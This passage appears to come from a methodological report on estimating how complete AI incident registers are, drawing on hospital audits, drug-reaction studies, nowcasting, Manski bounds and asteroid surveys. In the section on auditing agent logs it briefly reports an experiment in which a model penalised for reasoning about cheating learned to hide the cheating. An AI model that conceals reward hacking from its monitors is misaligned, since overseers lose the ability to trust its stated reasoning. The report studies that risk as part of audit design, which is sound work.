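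Counts of what a company has removed or banned are not much help either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an attempt to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, and notes that the public data could not give an absolute rate. One of its sources was OpenAI's count of content it had acted against on its own initiative. More than 80 percent of the actions in 2024 came from a single bulk removal of shared links, after OpenAI dropped the feature that made them discoverable.

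A company could produce a much better estimate by having reviewers check samples of real conversations. Suppose it has 10 million conversations in a month and its detector flags 20,000 as showing suicidal intent. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged conversations at random and find that 300 are genuine, which suggests 12,000 genuine cases among those flagged. They also check 10,000 unflagged conversations and find two that the detector missed, which suggests about 2,000 more. If the chatbot responded badly in 30 of the 300 genuine cases, the failure rate is 10 percent, and applying that rate to all 14,000 cases gives about 1,400 poor responses for the month. The estimate of missed conversations is very uncertain because it is based on only two cases, but readers could see that from the published numbers.

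Sampling on this scale is feasible. For one study, Anthropic randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations from 13 days of use in April 2025. In pilot tests, it refined its definitions until Claude's labels agreed with human labels more than 80 percent of the time. Counting rare events requires much greater accuracy. If one conversation in 1,000 involves suicidal intent and the software wrongly flags just 1 percent of the others, false alarms will outnumber real cases by about ten to one.

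Outsiders can also take part without reading anyone's messages. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only grouped results. Anthropic could check their work for accuracy and remove private, confidential or dangerous details, but had no other say over what they published. This would partly solve the problem of a company measuring itself, though Anthropic still drew the samples and ran the software.

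The pilot also showed that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong, which would inflate a count of harms. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations beforehand.

For a completeness estimate, the most useful disclosures would be:

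- the number of conversations, as well as users, by country and month
- the share that involve the risk in question, with the detector's error rates
- the failure rate in a random sample of those conversations, for each model, with the definition of failure
- the number of different people affected

If Google and the companion apps published the same figures, nobody would have to apply OpenAI's rate to their users. The figures would still not cover products that other firms build on these models. Anthropic's pilot left out business customers and people who use Claude through another company's software, so it would have missed a dieting app built on Claude that gave dangerous advice.

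## Searching directly for unreported incidents

An auditor can draw a random sample of activity, such as hospital stays or chatbot conversations, search each item for incidents by a fixed procedure, and check how many of those incidents the register already holds. That share is the register's completeness for the incidents the procedure can find. The auditor doesn't need an existing reference register, because the search produces a small one. For example, the benefits agency's auditors found 30 mistakes when they rechecked 1,000 random decisions. They could also have measured the completeness of the complaints file by checking how many of those 30 mistakes it contained.

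The drawback is the amount of searching required. If the complaints file is 2 percent complete, it will probably contain at most one of the 30 mistakes. To expect ten matches, the auditors would need to find about 500 mistakes, which would mean rechecking almost 17,000 decisions.

### What auditors found in hospitals

Hospital auditors can search patients' medical records. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG), used a random sample of 780 patients from the roughly one million who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Medical coders and nurses screened the records for signs of harm. Physicians then read 420 cases in full and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient badly enough to need treatment, whether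 or not anyone had made a mistake.

The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had recorded 40, or 14 percent (roughly 10 to 18 percent, allowing for sampling error). Severity made little difference, as staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled someone. They had reported every fall, but only one of 17 events involving catheters.

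Administrators attributed most of the gap to staff who did not think the event was reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. The administrators were guessing at other people's reasons two years later. But none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of what staff should report, so confusion about the requirements is a plausible explanation. Even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the systems would have captured only 38 percent of events. The 14 percent figure may be slightly low, because some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of lawsuits.

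*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) reported a much lower figure. Reviewers searched the records of 795 adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004 for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated each one. They counted any unintended physical injury from medical care that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or killed the patient. The record review found 354 such injuries, an automated screen of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, or about 1 percent. According to American Medical News (2011), those four included none of the deaths.

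The paper's combined total of 393 events is the sum of the three methods' counts (354 + 35 + 4), so either no two methods found the same event or the paper counted some events twice. Double counting seems more likely, because the record review and the automated screen each found four deaths, and only about nine of the 795 patients died. The reporting rate is about 1 percent either way, but nobody could use these counts for capture-recapture.

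Classen and colleagues also checked the trigger method at one hospital by having a separate team read everything available on each patient in the sample. The method had identified 94.9 percent of the patients the team judged to have been harmed, and the voluntary system had identified none of them.

All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so neglect probably doesn't explain the 1 percent. The inspector general's figure of 14 percent may be higher partly because the office accepted infection logs and committee minutes as evidence that a hospital had captured an event.

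The office repeated its audit with patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events (35 percent) and missed 49 percent. The office could not tell for the other 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, so the true capture rate is between 35 and 51 percent. This is probably an improvement on the first audit's 14 percent, but the second audit explicitly counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Reviews of medical records had flagged more than half of the captured events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm.

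Hospitals are known to have reported only 12 of the 266 events, or 4.5 percent, to an outside body. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported five of those, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). They reported the other seven voluntarily. The total excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential.

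Five out of 15 also overstates compliance, because the 15 exclude reportable events that hospitals never captured. The same memo's figures for the 2008 patients avoid this problem. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events (12 percent), and hospitals reported three events to the states. If those three were among the 35, compliance was 9 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a completeness of 1 percent for the states' files.

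### Drug reactions, falls and road crashes

Doctors can report suspected side effects of medicines to a national scheme. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies that had searched intensively for such reactions, for instance by monitoring patients, and then checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had gone unreported. The studies used different methods, and the middle half of them found rates between 82 and 98 percent. Serious reactions were not always reported more often, with a median of 95 percent unreported in five hospital studies and 85 percent in 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

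Compulsory reporting helps, but the records can still be incomplete in a misleading way. US nursing homes must record falls that cause major injury, and the government uses those records to publish a fall rate for each home. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* compared the records with hospital bills. Homes failed to report nearly 18,400 of 42,000 falls in one year, and the unreported share ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, according to the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported their falls, so a family that chose a home for its low rate might have chosen one with poor records. Ranking AI companies by the number of incidents they report would likewise tempt people to choose a company for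 its low count.

Many road crashes never enter police files, even though crashes are harder to hide than dosing errors. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that police receive no report of roughly 60 percent of crashes that damage only property and about a third of those that injure someone. It bases these estimates partly on telephone surveys that ask people about their crashes. An audit of police files alone could not have found the unreported crashes, because the files don't include them.

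### Reports that leave out the AI

An AI incident can also be entered in a register without any record that AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. AI may therefore have contributed in as many as 256 reports, more than twice the number they could identify.

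An auditor could avoid this problem by starting from patients instead of reports. For software that detects tumours, she might draw 5,000 scans at random and have radiologists reread them without seeing the software's results. She would then follow up the patients whose tumours the software had missed and look up each resulting injury in the agency's database. The rereading would be expensive, and she would still have to decide whether each patient's doctor would have found the tumour without the software.

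### Auditing an AI system's logs

A company that runs AI agents could use the hospitals' trigger method on its own logs. Its triggers might include a refund, a restored backup, or a user who types "undo that". Suppose the company samples 20,000 tasks and 1,000 of them contain a trigger. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 100 incidents, nine of which are already in the company's incident file. They also read 1,000 of the 19,000 tasks without a trigger and find two incidents, neither in the file.

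Those two represent about 38 incidents among the 19,000, so the whole sample contained about 138 incidents and the file is about 6.5 percent complete. If the reviewers had read only the tasks with triggers, they would have estimated 9 percent.

The 2,000 reviews would take 500 hours at 15 minutes each. That is feasible when one task in 145 goes wrong, as it does here. If only one in 100,000 went wrong, the company would have to sample 10 million tasks to expect 100 incidents, so it would depend almost entirely on its triggers to find them.

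Reviewers also need enough detail to recognise a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep activity logs and document the system and the tools it used. The logs may include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. But the paper cites an experiment in which training that penalised a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the cheating, so a reviewer who relied on the stated reasoning could miss the incidents that matter most.

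Privacy is a serious obstacle, because logs contain medical questions, passwords and other people's emails. The company could remove names and dates from the logs before the reviewers see them, but it may then be impossible to match an incident to an entry in a register. Someone inside the company would have to keep a key linking the redacted logs to the originals and do the matching.

The company's lawyers might also object, because an audit that documents 138 incidents gives anyone suing the company a list to use against it. McGregor thinks this fear keeps companies from writing things down. A 2005 law gives American hospitals some protection by shielding what they send to patient safety organisations. A similar law for AI audits would probably make companies more willing to look for incidents, but it would also make it harder for victims to obtain evidence.

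Logs can't show harm that happens outside the system. A user may follow bad advice a week after the conversation ends, and a hiring program's log records that an applicant was rejected but not whether they deserved the job.

The EU already requires some monitoring that could include such audits. As Mengesha and colleagues note, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, and the Code of Practice contains similar duties for the most capable models. Neither specifies how to analyse the data, so a company could count only the complaints it receives and miss failures that nobody reported.

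### Asking users, victims and staff

A survey can reach people harmed by any company's system, including those whose conversations nobody kept. It can also measure reporting directly by asking victims whether they told anyone. The 4.8 percent complaint rate for fraud victims comes from such surveys, but the surveys are old and do not separate scams that use AI from other scams.

Surveys of rare harms have to be large. If one adult in 500 lost money to a deepfake scam last year, a survey of 10,000 people would reach about 20 victims, of whom perhaps one had complained. Mistaken claims could also outnumber true ones. If 0.5 percent of the other 9,980 people wrongly reported such a loss, because they misremembered the year or took an ordinary scam for a deepfake, they would add about 50 false cases to the 20 real ones. Researchers would have to interview all 70 people to tell them apart, and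 some real victims would be too ashamed to answer honestly.

Surveys also miss incidents that respondents don't know about. A telephone survey works for road crashes because drivers know they crashed, but a rejected job applicant doesn't know that a program misread her CV. Someone who died after taking a chatbot's advice can't respond, though relatives can sometimes help. Wei and Heim describe an emergency-room study in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families pointed out others.

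Staff are better placed to see failures that a company has kept quiet. The wording of the questions matters because hospital staff apparently did not regard most of the unreported events as reportable. An engineer asked whether she has seen an "AI incident" may say no for the same reason. A better question would be whether she has had to reverse something an agent did without permission.

If four engineers describe the same failure in the survey, a simple total counts it four times. To correct for this, researchers could ask each engineer how many colleagues also saw the failure, then give each of the four answers a weight of a quarter.

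Staff surveys are cheap, but in a team of five a detailed answer may identify who gave it. An outside body could collect the answers and publish only totals for large groups. It should probably have no role in enforcement, since Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines deters people from reporting to schemes meant for learning. Surveys also miss any failure that nobody in the company noticed.

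### Planting test reports

A researcher could test an incident register by submitting invented reports and counting how many the editors accept, much as airport security services test their staff by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. Nobody appears to have published such a test of an AI register.

Planting reports would test only the last of the six filters between an incident and a database. If the AIID accepted 80 of 100 planted reports, but only 10 percent of real incidents led anyone to submit a report, the database would be only about 8 percent complete. The operators could still use the result to decide whether to spend money on more editors or on finding more incidents.

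An invented incident must not end up in a public database, where a journalist might believe it. Someone at the register would have to agree to the test and hold a sealed list of the fakes, so that they could be removed before publication. Even then, 100 fakes would be a lot of work for the AIID's two incident editors. The reports should also use invented companies and victims, to avoid accusing anyone of something that never happened. Sending false reports to a regulator without its consent might be illegal, although a regulator could plant some itself.

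A researcher could test the AIM without fakes by collecting 200 published articles that two people agree describe real AI incidents, then searching the AIM for each event. If 60 were missing, the OECD would have an error rate, which its description of the method does not give, and could trace where its software lost them. But the test would miss incidents that no newspaper covered.

### Borrowing a rate from another field

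All of these methods cost money, so someone might be tempted to borrow reporting rates from medicine and conclude that AI registers are probably 5 to 15 percent complete. The median drug study implies that 6 percent of reactions get reported, and the 2012 hospital audit found a reporting rate of 14 percent.

Reporting rates vary in other fields. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* collects several results for severe drug reactions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator receives reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

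| Event | Record that auditors checked | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries from care at three US hospitals | Voluntary incident reports | 1% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, in Canada | National drug-reaction scheme | 4% |
| Harm to Medicare patients in 2008 | Hospital incident systems | 14% |
| Life-threatening allergic reactions in 80 patients | Drug-reaction reports | 48% |
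| Falls with major injury in US nursing homes | Compulsory assessments | 57% |
| Severe skin reactions in 81 patients at one Australian centre | Drug-reaction reports | 72% |
| Wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft | Aviation regulator's database | 91% |

The reporting rate for severe skin reactions was 4 percent across Canada and 72 percent at a single Australian centre, although the medical problem is similar. At a single centre, a few conscientious doctors could raise the rate considerably. If the Australian rate cannot safely be applied to Canada, it is unlikely to hold for chatbot incidents.

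A borrowed rate would be right only if the two fields had similar definitions of harm and a similar mix of serious and minor cases. People in both fields would also need to be about as likely to notice harm and have about as much reason to report it. Hospital patients are surrounded by trained staff who record what happens to them, while most chatbot users are alone. The auditors in the other field must also have searched thoroughly, because any harm they missed makes the register they tested look more complete than it is.

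The registers would also have to collect reports in a similar way, and the comparison is especially weak on this point. The 14 percent is the share of harms recorded in the hospital's own system, which is equivalent to an AI company's internal file. A public database built from news articles is more like a list of hospital harms reported in newspapers, which would surely include far fewer than 14 percent of all harms. The 1 and 4.5 percent of hospital harms known to have reached outside bodies are somewhat closer comparisons, but hospitals, not journalists, reported those harms.

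The existing AI data also fit the borrowed range badly. If the AIID's 1,460 incidents were 15 percent of the total, about 9,700 incidents would have occurred. *Whose Risks Count?* catalogued 9,001, so nearly every AI incident would have reached one of three public databases. At 5 percent, the total would be 29,200, fewer than the roughly 40,000 incidents estimated from Zhang and colleagues' news reports. Their criteria are looser than the AIID's, so this doesn't rule out 5 percent, but it suggests that the AIID may contain less than 5 percent of even the incidents that reached the press.

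Completeness of 5 to 15 percent may be about right, or too low, for some kinds of AI incident. Robotaxis carry cameras and their operators must report crashes, so a regulator's file on them may be nearer to the aviation figure. The range is more useful for planning an audit than as a substitute for one. If an analyst expects a file to be 10 percent complete, an audit that finds 100 incidents should produce about ten that are also in the file, giving a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 17 percent. If only one is in the file, 10 percent was probably too high, and she will need a much larger sample to measure the true figure.

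## Correcting for late reports and stating the result

The number of matches an auditor finds also depends on when she looks. An incident from December may be missing from a register in January but present by June, so an audit in January would give a lower estimate of completeness than the same audit in June.

### Why recent months look quiet

The latest months in a register nearly always look emptier than they eventually will, because some reports about them have yet to arrive. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease counts and correct for it by nowcasting, which *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) describes as inferring the final, stable counts from provisional reports. The simplest version is a division:

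corrected count = count so far ÷ share of eventual reports that have already arrived

To correct for late reports, an analyst measures how long older incidents took to appear. Abraham and colleagues measured this delay for two kinds of incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Self-driving incidents had an average delay of 170 days. Deepfake incidents after 2021 had a median delay of one day and a mean of 17, and 97.7 percent appeared within four months.

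The paper describes the self-driving delays with a lognormal curve, meaning the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The paper gives no unit, but if the delays are in days, the median is about 17 days and the curve implies the shares below. The counts are invented and assume a register that will eventually hold 50 incidents from each month.

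| Time since the incidents | Share of reports in | Recorded so far | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 59% | 29 | 49 |
| 90 days | 74% | 37 | 50 |
| 180 days | 82% | 41 | 50 |
| 1 year | 88% | 44 | 50 |

Without the correction, incidents would appear to have fallen by a third within a year.

The curve does not fit the paper's other figures. Its mean is about 490 days, because a few extremely long delays pull it up. Abraham and colleagues excluded delays of more than five years, but cutting the curve off there lowers its mean to about 110 days, not the paper's 170. They also corrected only the last six months of the self-driving series, on the grounds that 95 percent of delays were shorter than that, but under the curve only 82 percent are. The curve may fit the delays badly, or the 170 days may come from a different set of records. An analyst with enough old incidents would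 do better to use the shares she observes than this curve.

It is also unclear what the delays measure. Abraham and colleagues subtract the incident's date from the report's date, and in the AIID a report is usually a news article. If they used the article's publication date, the delay excludes the time a contributor takes to submit the article and an editor takes to accept it. The one-day median for deepfakes would then measure how quickly journalists publish, and incidents would take longer to reach the AIID.

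Delays measured on recent incidents come out too short. If half of all incidents surface within a day and the other half after two years, every incident a register holds from the past 12 months will have surfaced within a day, and an analyst who looked only at those would conclude that no reports were outstanding. She should measure delays on incidents old enough for the slow reports to have arrived. This bias may affect the deepfake figures, since incidents from before 2019 often took several years to surface and some recent ones may too.

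Reporting delays can also change. If the AIID's lead editor took three months off, fewer reports than usual would have arrived and the corrected counts would be too low. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) estimates the number of events and the reporting probabilities together, so that both can vary with circumstances. A simpler precaution is to apply the correction to a copy of the register from two years ago and compare the result with the register's current counts for the same months.

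Dividing by the share of reports that have arrived also magnifies the effect of chance. If a fifth of reports normally arrive in the first month and the register holds two incidents, the best guess is ten, but anything from two to about 33 would be plausible. If the register holds none, the corrected count is zero whatever the share. Abraham and colleagues capped their deepfake correction at a factor of five to avoid implausible results, and they acknowledge that the cap may leave recent months undercounted.

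### Reports that never arrive

Nowcasting recovers only the incidents that somebody eventually reports. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) keeps the two problems apart. Its delay distribution covers only reported infections, and a separate term gives the proportion of infections that anyone observes. The equivalent for an incident register is:

recorded so far = incidents that occurred × share ever reported × share of those reports already in

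Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred three months ago and people will eventually report 10 percent of them. If 74 percent of those reports are in, the register holds 74 incidents. Nowcasting raises the count to 100 but doesn't include the 900 incidents that will never be reported. The register is 7.4 percent complete today and will eventually be 10 percent complete, so anyone who publishes a figure should say which of the two it is. An even easier option is to choose a period old enough that the difference is small.

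### Combining estimates that disagree

Two methods will often give different answers even after this correction. Sometimes this is because they cover different incidents, so the analyst should begin by dividing the incidents into strata, or subgroups, by harm, severity, sector or country. Suppose a register holds 90 of 100 robotaxi injuries and 100 of 100,000 wrongly refused loans. It is 90 percent complete for the injuries and 0.1 percent for the loans. Pooling the incidents gives 0.19 percent and averaging the two percentages gives 45 percent, but neither figure is useful to someone asking about robotaxis or loans.

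Within a stratum, the confirmed incidents from every available source, after removing duplicates, set a floor for the total.

Averaging is also a poor way to settle a disagreement within a stratum, because the analyst often knows whether each method errs high or low. If capture-recapture from two news-based databases underestimates the total and failure rates from difficult tests overestimate it, the true total probably lies between the two estimates, and she can publish them as a range. If both methods underestimate it, the true total is probably above the higher estimate, and averaging would move her further from it.

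### Limits that need no guess about the missing cases

An analyst who knows nothing about the missing cases can still calculate limits by assuming each extreme in turn. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. For example, the second hospital audit's result would be 35 percent if the hospitals captured none of the uncertain events and 51 percent if they captured all of them.

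Manski bounds also show how little a sparse register reveals about the incidents it lacks. Suppose a register is 20 percent complete and half of its incidents are severe. Those severe incidents make up 10 percent of all incidents. The missing 80 percent could all be minor or all be severe, so the true severe share is between 10 and 90 percent:

lowest share = completeness × share in the register

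highest share = lowest share + (1 − completeness)

If the analyst knows only that completeness is between 5 and 20 percent, she has to use 5 percent, and the limits widen to 2.5 and 97.5 percent. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest using such bounds to test whether systems with more automation do more harm. The AIID favours highly visible events, and the bounds, which widen as the unreported fraction grows, would show how much of an apparent effect this bias could explain.

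Such wide limits are of little practical use, as researchers found early in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), so few people had taken a test that researchers could conclude almost nothing about the infection rate without assuming something about the untested. Even with the paper's monotonicity assumptions, which restrict how infection rates can differ between groups, the range was about 50 percentage points wide.

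A weak assumption about the direction of selection can narrow the range considerably. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) restricted only the direction in which testing was selective and obtained much narrower limits, tight enough to rule out a flu-like fatality rate, which some people were still proposing at the time. For the incident register, we can reasonably assume that severe incidents are at least as likely to be recorded as minor ones. The severe share among the missing incidents is then no higher than 50 percent, and the range shrinks from 10–90 percent to 10–50 percent.

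### When to give no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of harm and exposure into four tiers by the evidence behind them. The weakest input determines the confidence in the result.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports that the law requires |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | The estimate of chatbot conversations about self-harm |
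| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A harm with no usable public figures |
| 4 | Abstain | A range too wide to be useful |

The paper also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, *u*. If the estimate is *X*, there is a 95 percent chance that the true value lies between *X* ÷ *u* and *X* × *u*. An estimate of 1,000 with a factor of 2 has a range of 500 to 2,000. The paper uses a lognormal distribution because the quantities cannot be negative and the estimates may be wrong by a large multiple. If a database shows that at least 600 incidents occurred, the analyst cuts off the part of the distribution below 600. The analyst chooses *u* by judgement, and the paper gives no formula for it.

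When an analyst multiplies two uncertain numbers, such as exposure and a failure rate, their factors combine. If the errors are independent:

ln *u* = √[(ln *u*₁)² + (ln *u*₂)²]

Factors of 2 and 5 give a combined factor of about 5.8. If the same mistake inflated both numbers, the combined factor could be as high as 10.

The range runs from *X* ÷ *u* to *X* × *u*, so it spans more than a factor of 100 when *u* is greater than 10. They give no estimate in that case, or if experts cannot agree. They regard abstaining as a finding in itself, because it shows that the evidence cannot support even a rough figure.

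This rule is sensible for a central estimate, but an analyst who follows it may still be able to publish an upper or lower bound. A strict analyst would not have given a central estimate for self-harm, because varying just two of the assumptions changed the total more than 100-fold. She could still have reported that the AIID's six individual cases were at most 0.01 percent of the poor responses, since that holds for every total in the range.

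### From three estimates to one sentence

Suppose chatbots in a country called Norland sometimes give wrong advice about medicine doses, and some users end up in hospital. An analyst wants to know what share of the 2025 admissions were in the AIID on 1 October 2026. After removing duplicates and checking each case, she finds 40 in the AIID and 100 in the AIM, with 25 in both, so at least 115 admissions occurred.

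She has three estimates of the total:

- **Overlap between the databases.** Chapman's formula gives 158 admissions. This is probably too low, because both databases depend on the press.
- **Hospital audit.** Auditors review a random 5 percent of the country's admissions for medicine poisoning and find 20 that followed a chatbot's advice, which suggests 400 in total. This is also probably too low, because some patients never mention the chatbot.
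- **Use and failure rates.** People had 20 million conversations about doses. Chatbots gave wrong answers to 1 percent of questions in a difficult test, and a survey suggests that one wrong answer in 100 leads to an admission. This gives 2,000 admissions, probably too many because ordinary questions are easier. The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor of 2.

| Method | Admissions | 95% range | AIID completeness | Probable error in the total |
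|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 158 | 127–190 | 21–31% | Too low |
| Hospital audit | 400 | 240–620 | 6–17% | Too low |
| Use and failure rates | 2,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1–4% | Too high |

The ranges do not overlap, but the estimates are compatible once she takes the direction of each error into account. The audit gives the better lower limit, because it reaches patients whom no journalist wrote about. She takes the bottom of its range, 240, and the top of the range from use and failure rates, 4,000. The upper limit is about 17 times the lower one, well within the factor of 100, so she publishes:

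> On 1 October 2026, the AI Incident Database included 40 hospital admissions in Norland in 2025 that followed wrong dosing advice from a chatbot. The estimated total is 240 to 4,000, so the database was about 1 to 17 percent complete for these admissions. The lower total comes from a hospital audit, and the upper one comes from usage data and failure rates.

She should add that this is not a 95 percent interval, since its two ends depend on different data and assumptions. She should also publish her definition, her matching rule and the three separate estimates, so that someone who distrusts the survey can replace it.

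The date of a count matters because the AIID's counts for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data warns. Dividing an old count by a new estimate of the total could make the AIID look less complete than it is.

### Signs that an estimate is wrong

Some errors are visible without any new data:

- Completeness rises when the definition narrows, although the register has gained no records. The analyst has changed the question, and the register has not improved.
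- The estimated total is smaller than the number of confirmed incidents, or completeness exceeds 100 percent. Duplicates and mismatched units are common causes.
- Recent counts keep ending up higher than the nowcast predicted, which suggests that reports take longer to arrive than the analyst assumed.
- A slightly looser matching rule halves the estimated total. The result then depends mainly on how she matched the records.
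- The same document supplies both the numerator and the denominator, as OpenAI's statement about suicidal users could have done.
- The range is narrow but covers only sampling error, while the estimate depends on an assumption that nobody has tested.

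## How completeness targets have worked for asteroids, disease and deaths

Once someone can estimate completeness, they can also set a target for it. NASA has been working since 1998 to find 90 percent of the larger asteroids near Earth, and the World Health Organization (WHO) once asked countries to find 70 percent of infectious tuberculosis cases. Polio surveillance and death registration also have numerical standards. All four depend on estimates because nobody has counted every asteroid, case or death.

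### One asteroid goal met, one missed

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. In 1992 NASA concluded that those more than a kilometre across were the most dangerous and that a survey could find most of them within a decade, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). A congressional committee asked for such a survey in 1994. In May 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the objects of that size within ten years, according to a newsletter republished by SpaceRef (2000). The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reported that NASA was close to the goal by 2009, and *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) concluded that the goal had been met.

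Part of NASA's progress toward the 90 percent target came from a lower estimate of the total number of large objects. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *JPL Selected for Near-Earth Object Program Office* (1998) put the total at 2,000. Two years later, astronomers knew of 410 large objects, and the newsletter described the survey as about halfway to 90 percent, which implies a total of about 900. With a total of 2,000, the same 410 objects would have put NASA less than a quarter of the way there. The lower estimate was a scientific correction, but anyone who followed only the percentage would have credited all of the progress to the telescopes.

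In December 2005 Congress set a harder goal, to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years. The law, as published by GovInfo, measures progress against "statistically predicted populations", so scientists estimate the total and can revise it. NASA missed the deadline and had found about 45 percent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

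### Counting asteroids nobody has seen

*The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) describes the two main ways astronomers estimate the total. The first, a form of capture-recapture, estimates the catalogue's completeness from the share of a telescope's detections that are already in the catalogue. It assumes that known and unknown asteroids are equally easy to detect.

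Some asteroids are harder to find than others because their orbits keep them out of view for years. Astronomers simulate the surveys to correct for this. They can also check their assumptions better than most people who estimate hidden populations. *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* (2021) repeated the analysis separately for four surveys and found no significant differences. Replacing the assumed orbits with a newer set also made almost no difference to the estimated total.

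The second method estimates what share of asteroids a telescope would detect, then uses that share to calculate how many exist. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that sorts possible asteroids into groups by orbit and brightness. The model places many imaginary asteroids in each group and calculates what share the telescope would have detected, given where it pointed, how bright they would have appeared, and how much their motion would have smeared the image. If the telescope would have detected 20 percent of the imaginary asteroids in a group, and it detected 40 real ones, then about 200 real asteroids exist in that group. The full model estimates all the groups together by simulating how asteroids drift in from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, and fitting the results to more than 15,000 objects that the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected from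 2013 to 2022.

Ordinary telescopes measure brightness, but both goals refer to diameter. A large dark asteroid can look the same as a small shiny one. The conversion is:

diameter in km = 1,329 × 10^(−*H*/5) ÷ √albedo

*H* is the absolute magnitude, a measure of brightness in which lower numbers are brighter, and albedo is the share of light the surface reflects. An asteroid with *H* = 22 is about 141 metres across if it reflects 14 percent of the light, 97 metres if it reflects 30 percent, and 305 metres if it reflects 3 percent. Infrared telescopes help in estimating size because they detect the asteroid's heat, but Nesvorný and colleagues used a sample of only 428 objects for albedo.

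The 2011 infrared study estimated that there are 981 asteroids larger than a kilometre and about 13,200 larger than 140 metres. A later study estimated 830 larger than a kilometre, give or take 60, and 20,000 larger than 140 metres, give or take 2,000, which is about 50 percent more than the earlier figure for that group. A catalogue of 9,000 asteroids over 140 metres would be 68 percent complete by the older estimate and 45 percent complete by the newer one.

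The estimate of 830 is also lower than the 862 large objects that NASA had already counted by July 2014, so dividing the count by the estimate gives a completeness of 104 percent. The count can exceed the estimate because 862 is within the margin of error, and because catalogues usually list sizes based on brightness, while the estimate allows for the full range of albedos.

Small errors matter more as a survey nears completion. The catalogue rounds magnitudes to one decimal place, which shifted the boundaries between size groups in an earlier study. That study estimated that there were 990 large asteroids, as Universe Today reported, and the corrected analysis gave 940. The correction lowers the total by 5 percent, but if astronomers had found 890, it would halve the number left to find. The catalogue's brightest group also lost 49 objects between October 2022 and March 2023 because astronomers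 had revised their magnitudes.

### How complete the asteroid catalogue is now

Completeness falls steeply as asteroids get smaller. Recent figures come from *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025), *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) and the 2025 audit.

| Diameter | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 90–95% | *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* |
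| Over 1 km | More than 95% | *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* |
| Over 140 m | About 45% | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 140 m to 1 km | About 40% | *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* |
| Over about 100 m | 26–34% | *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* |
| 45 to 140 m | About 10% | *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* |

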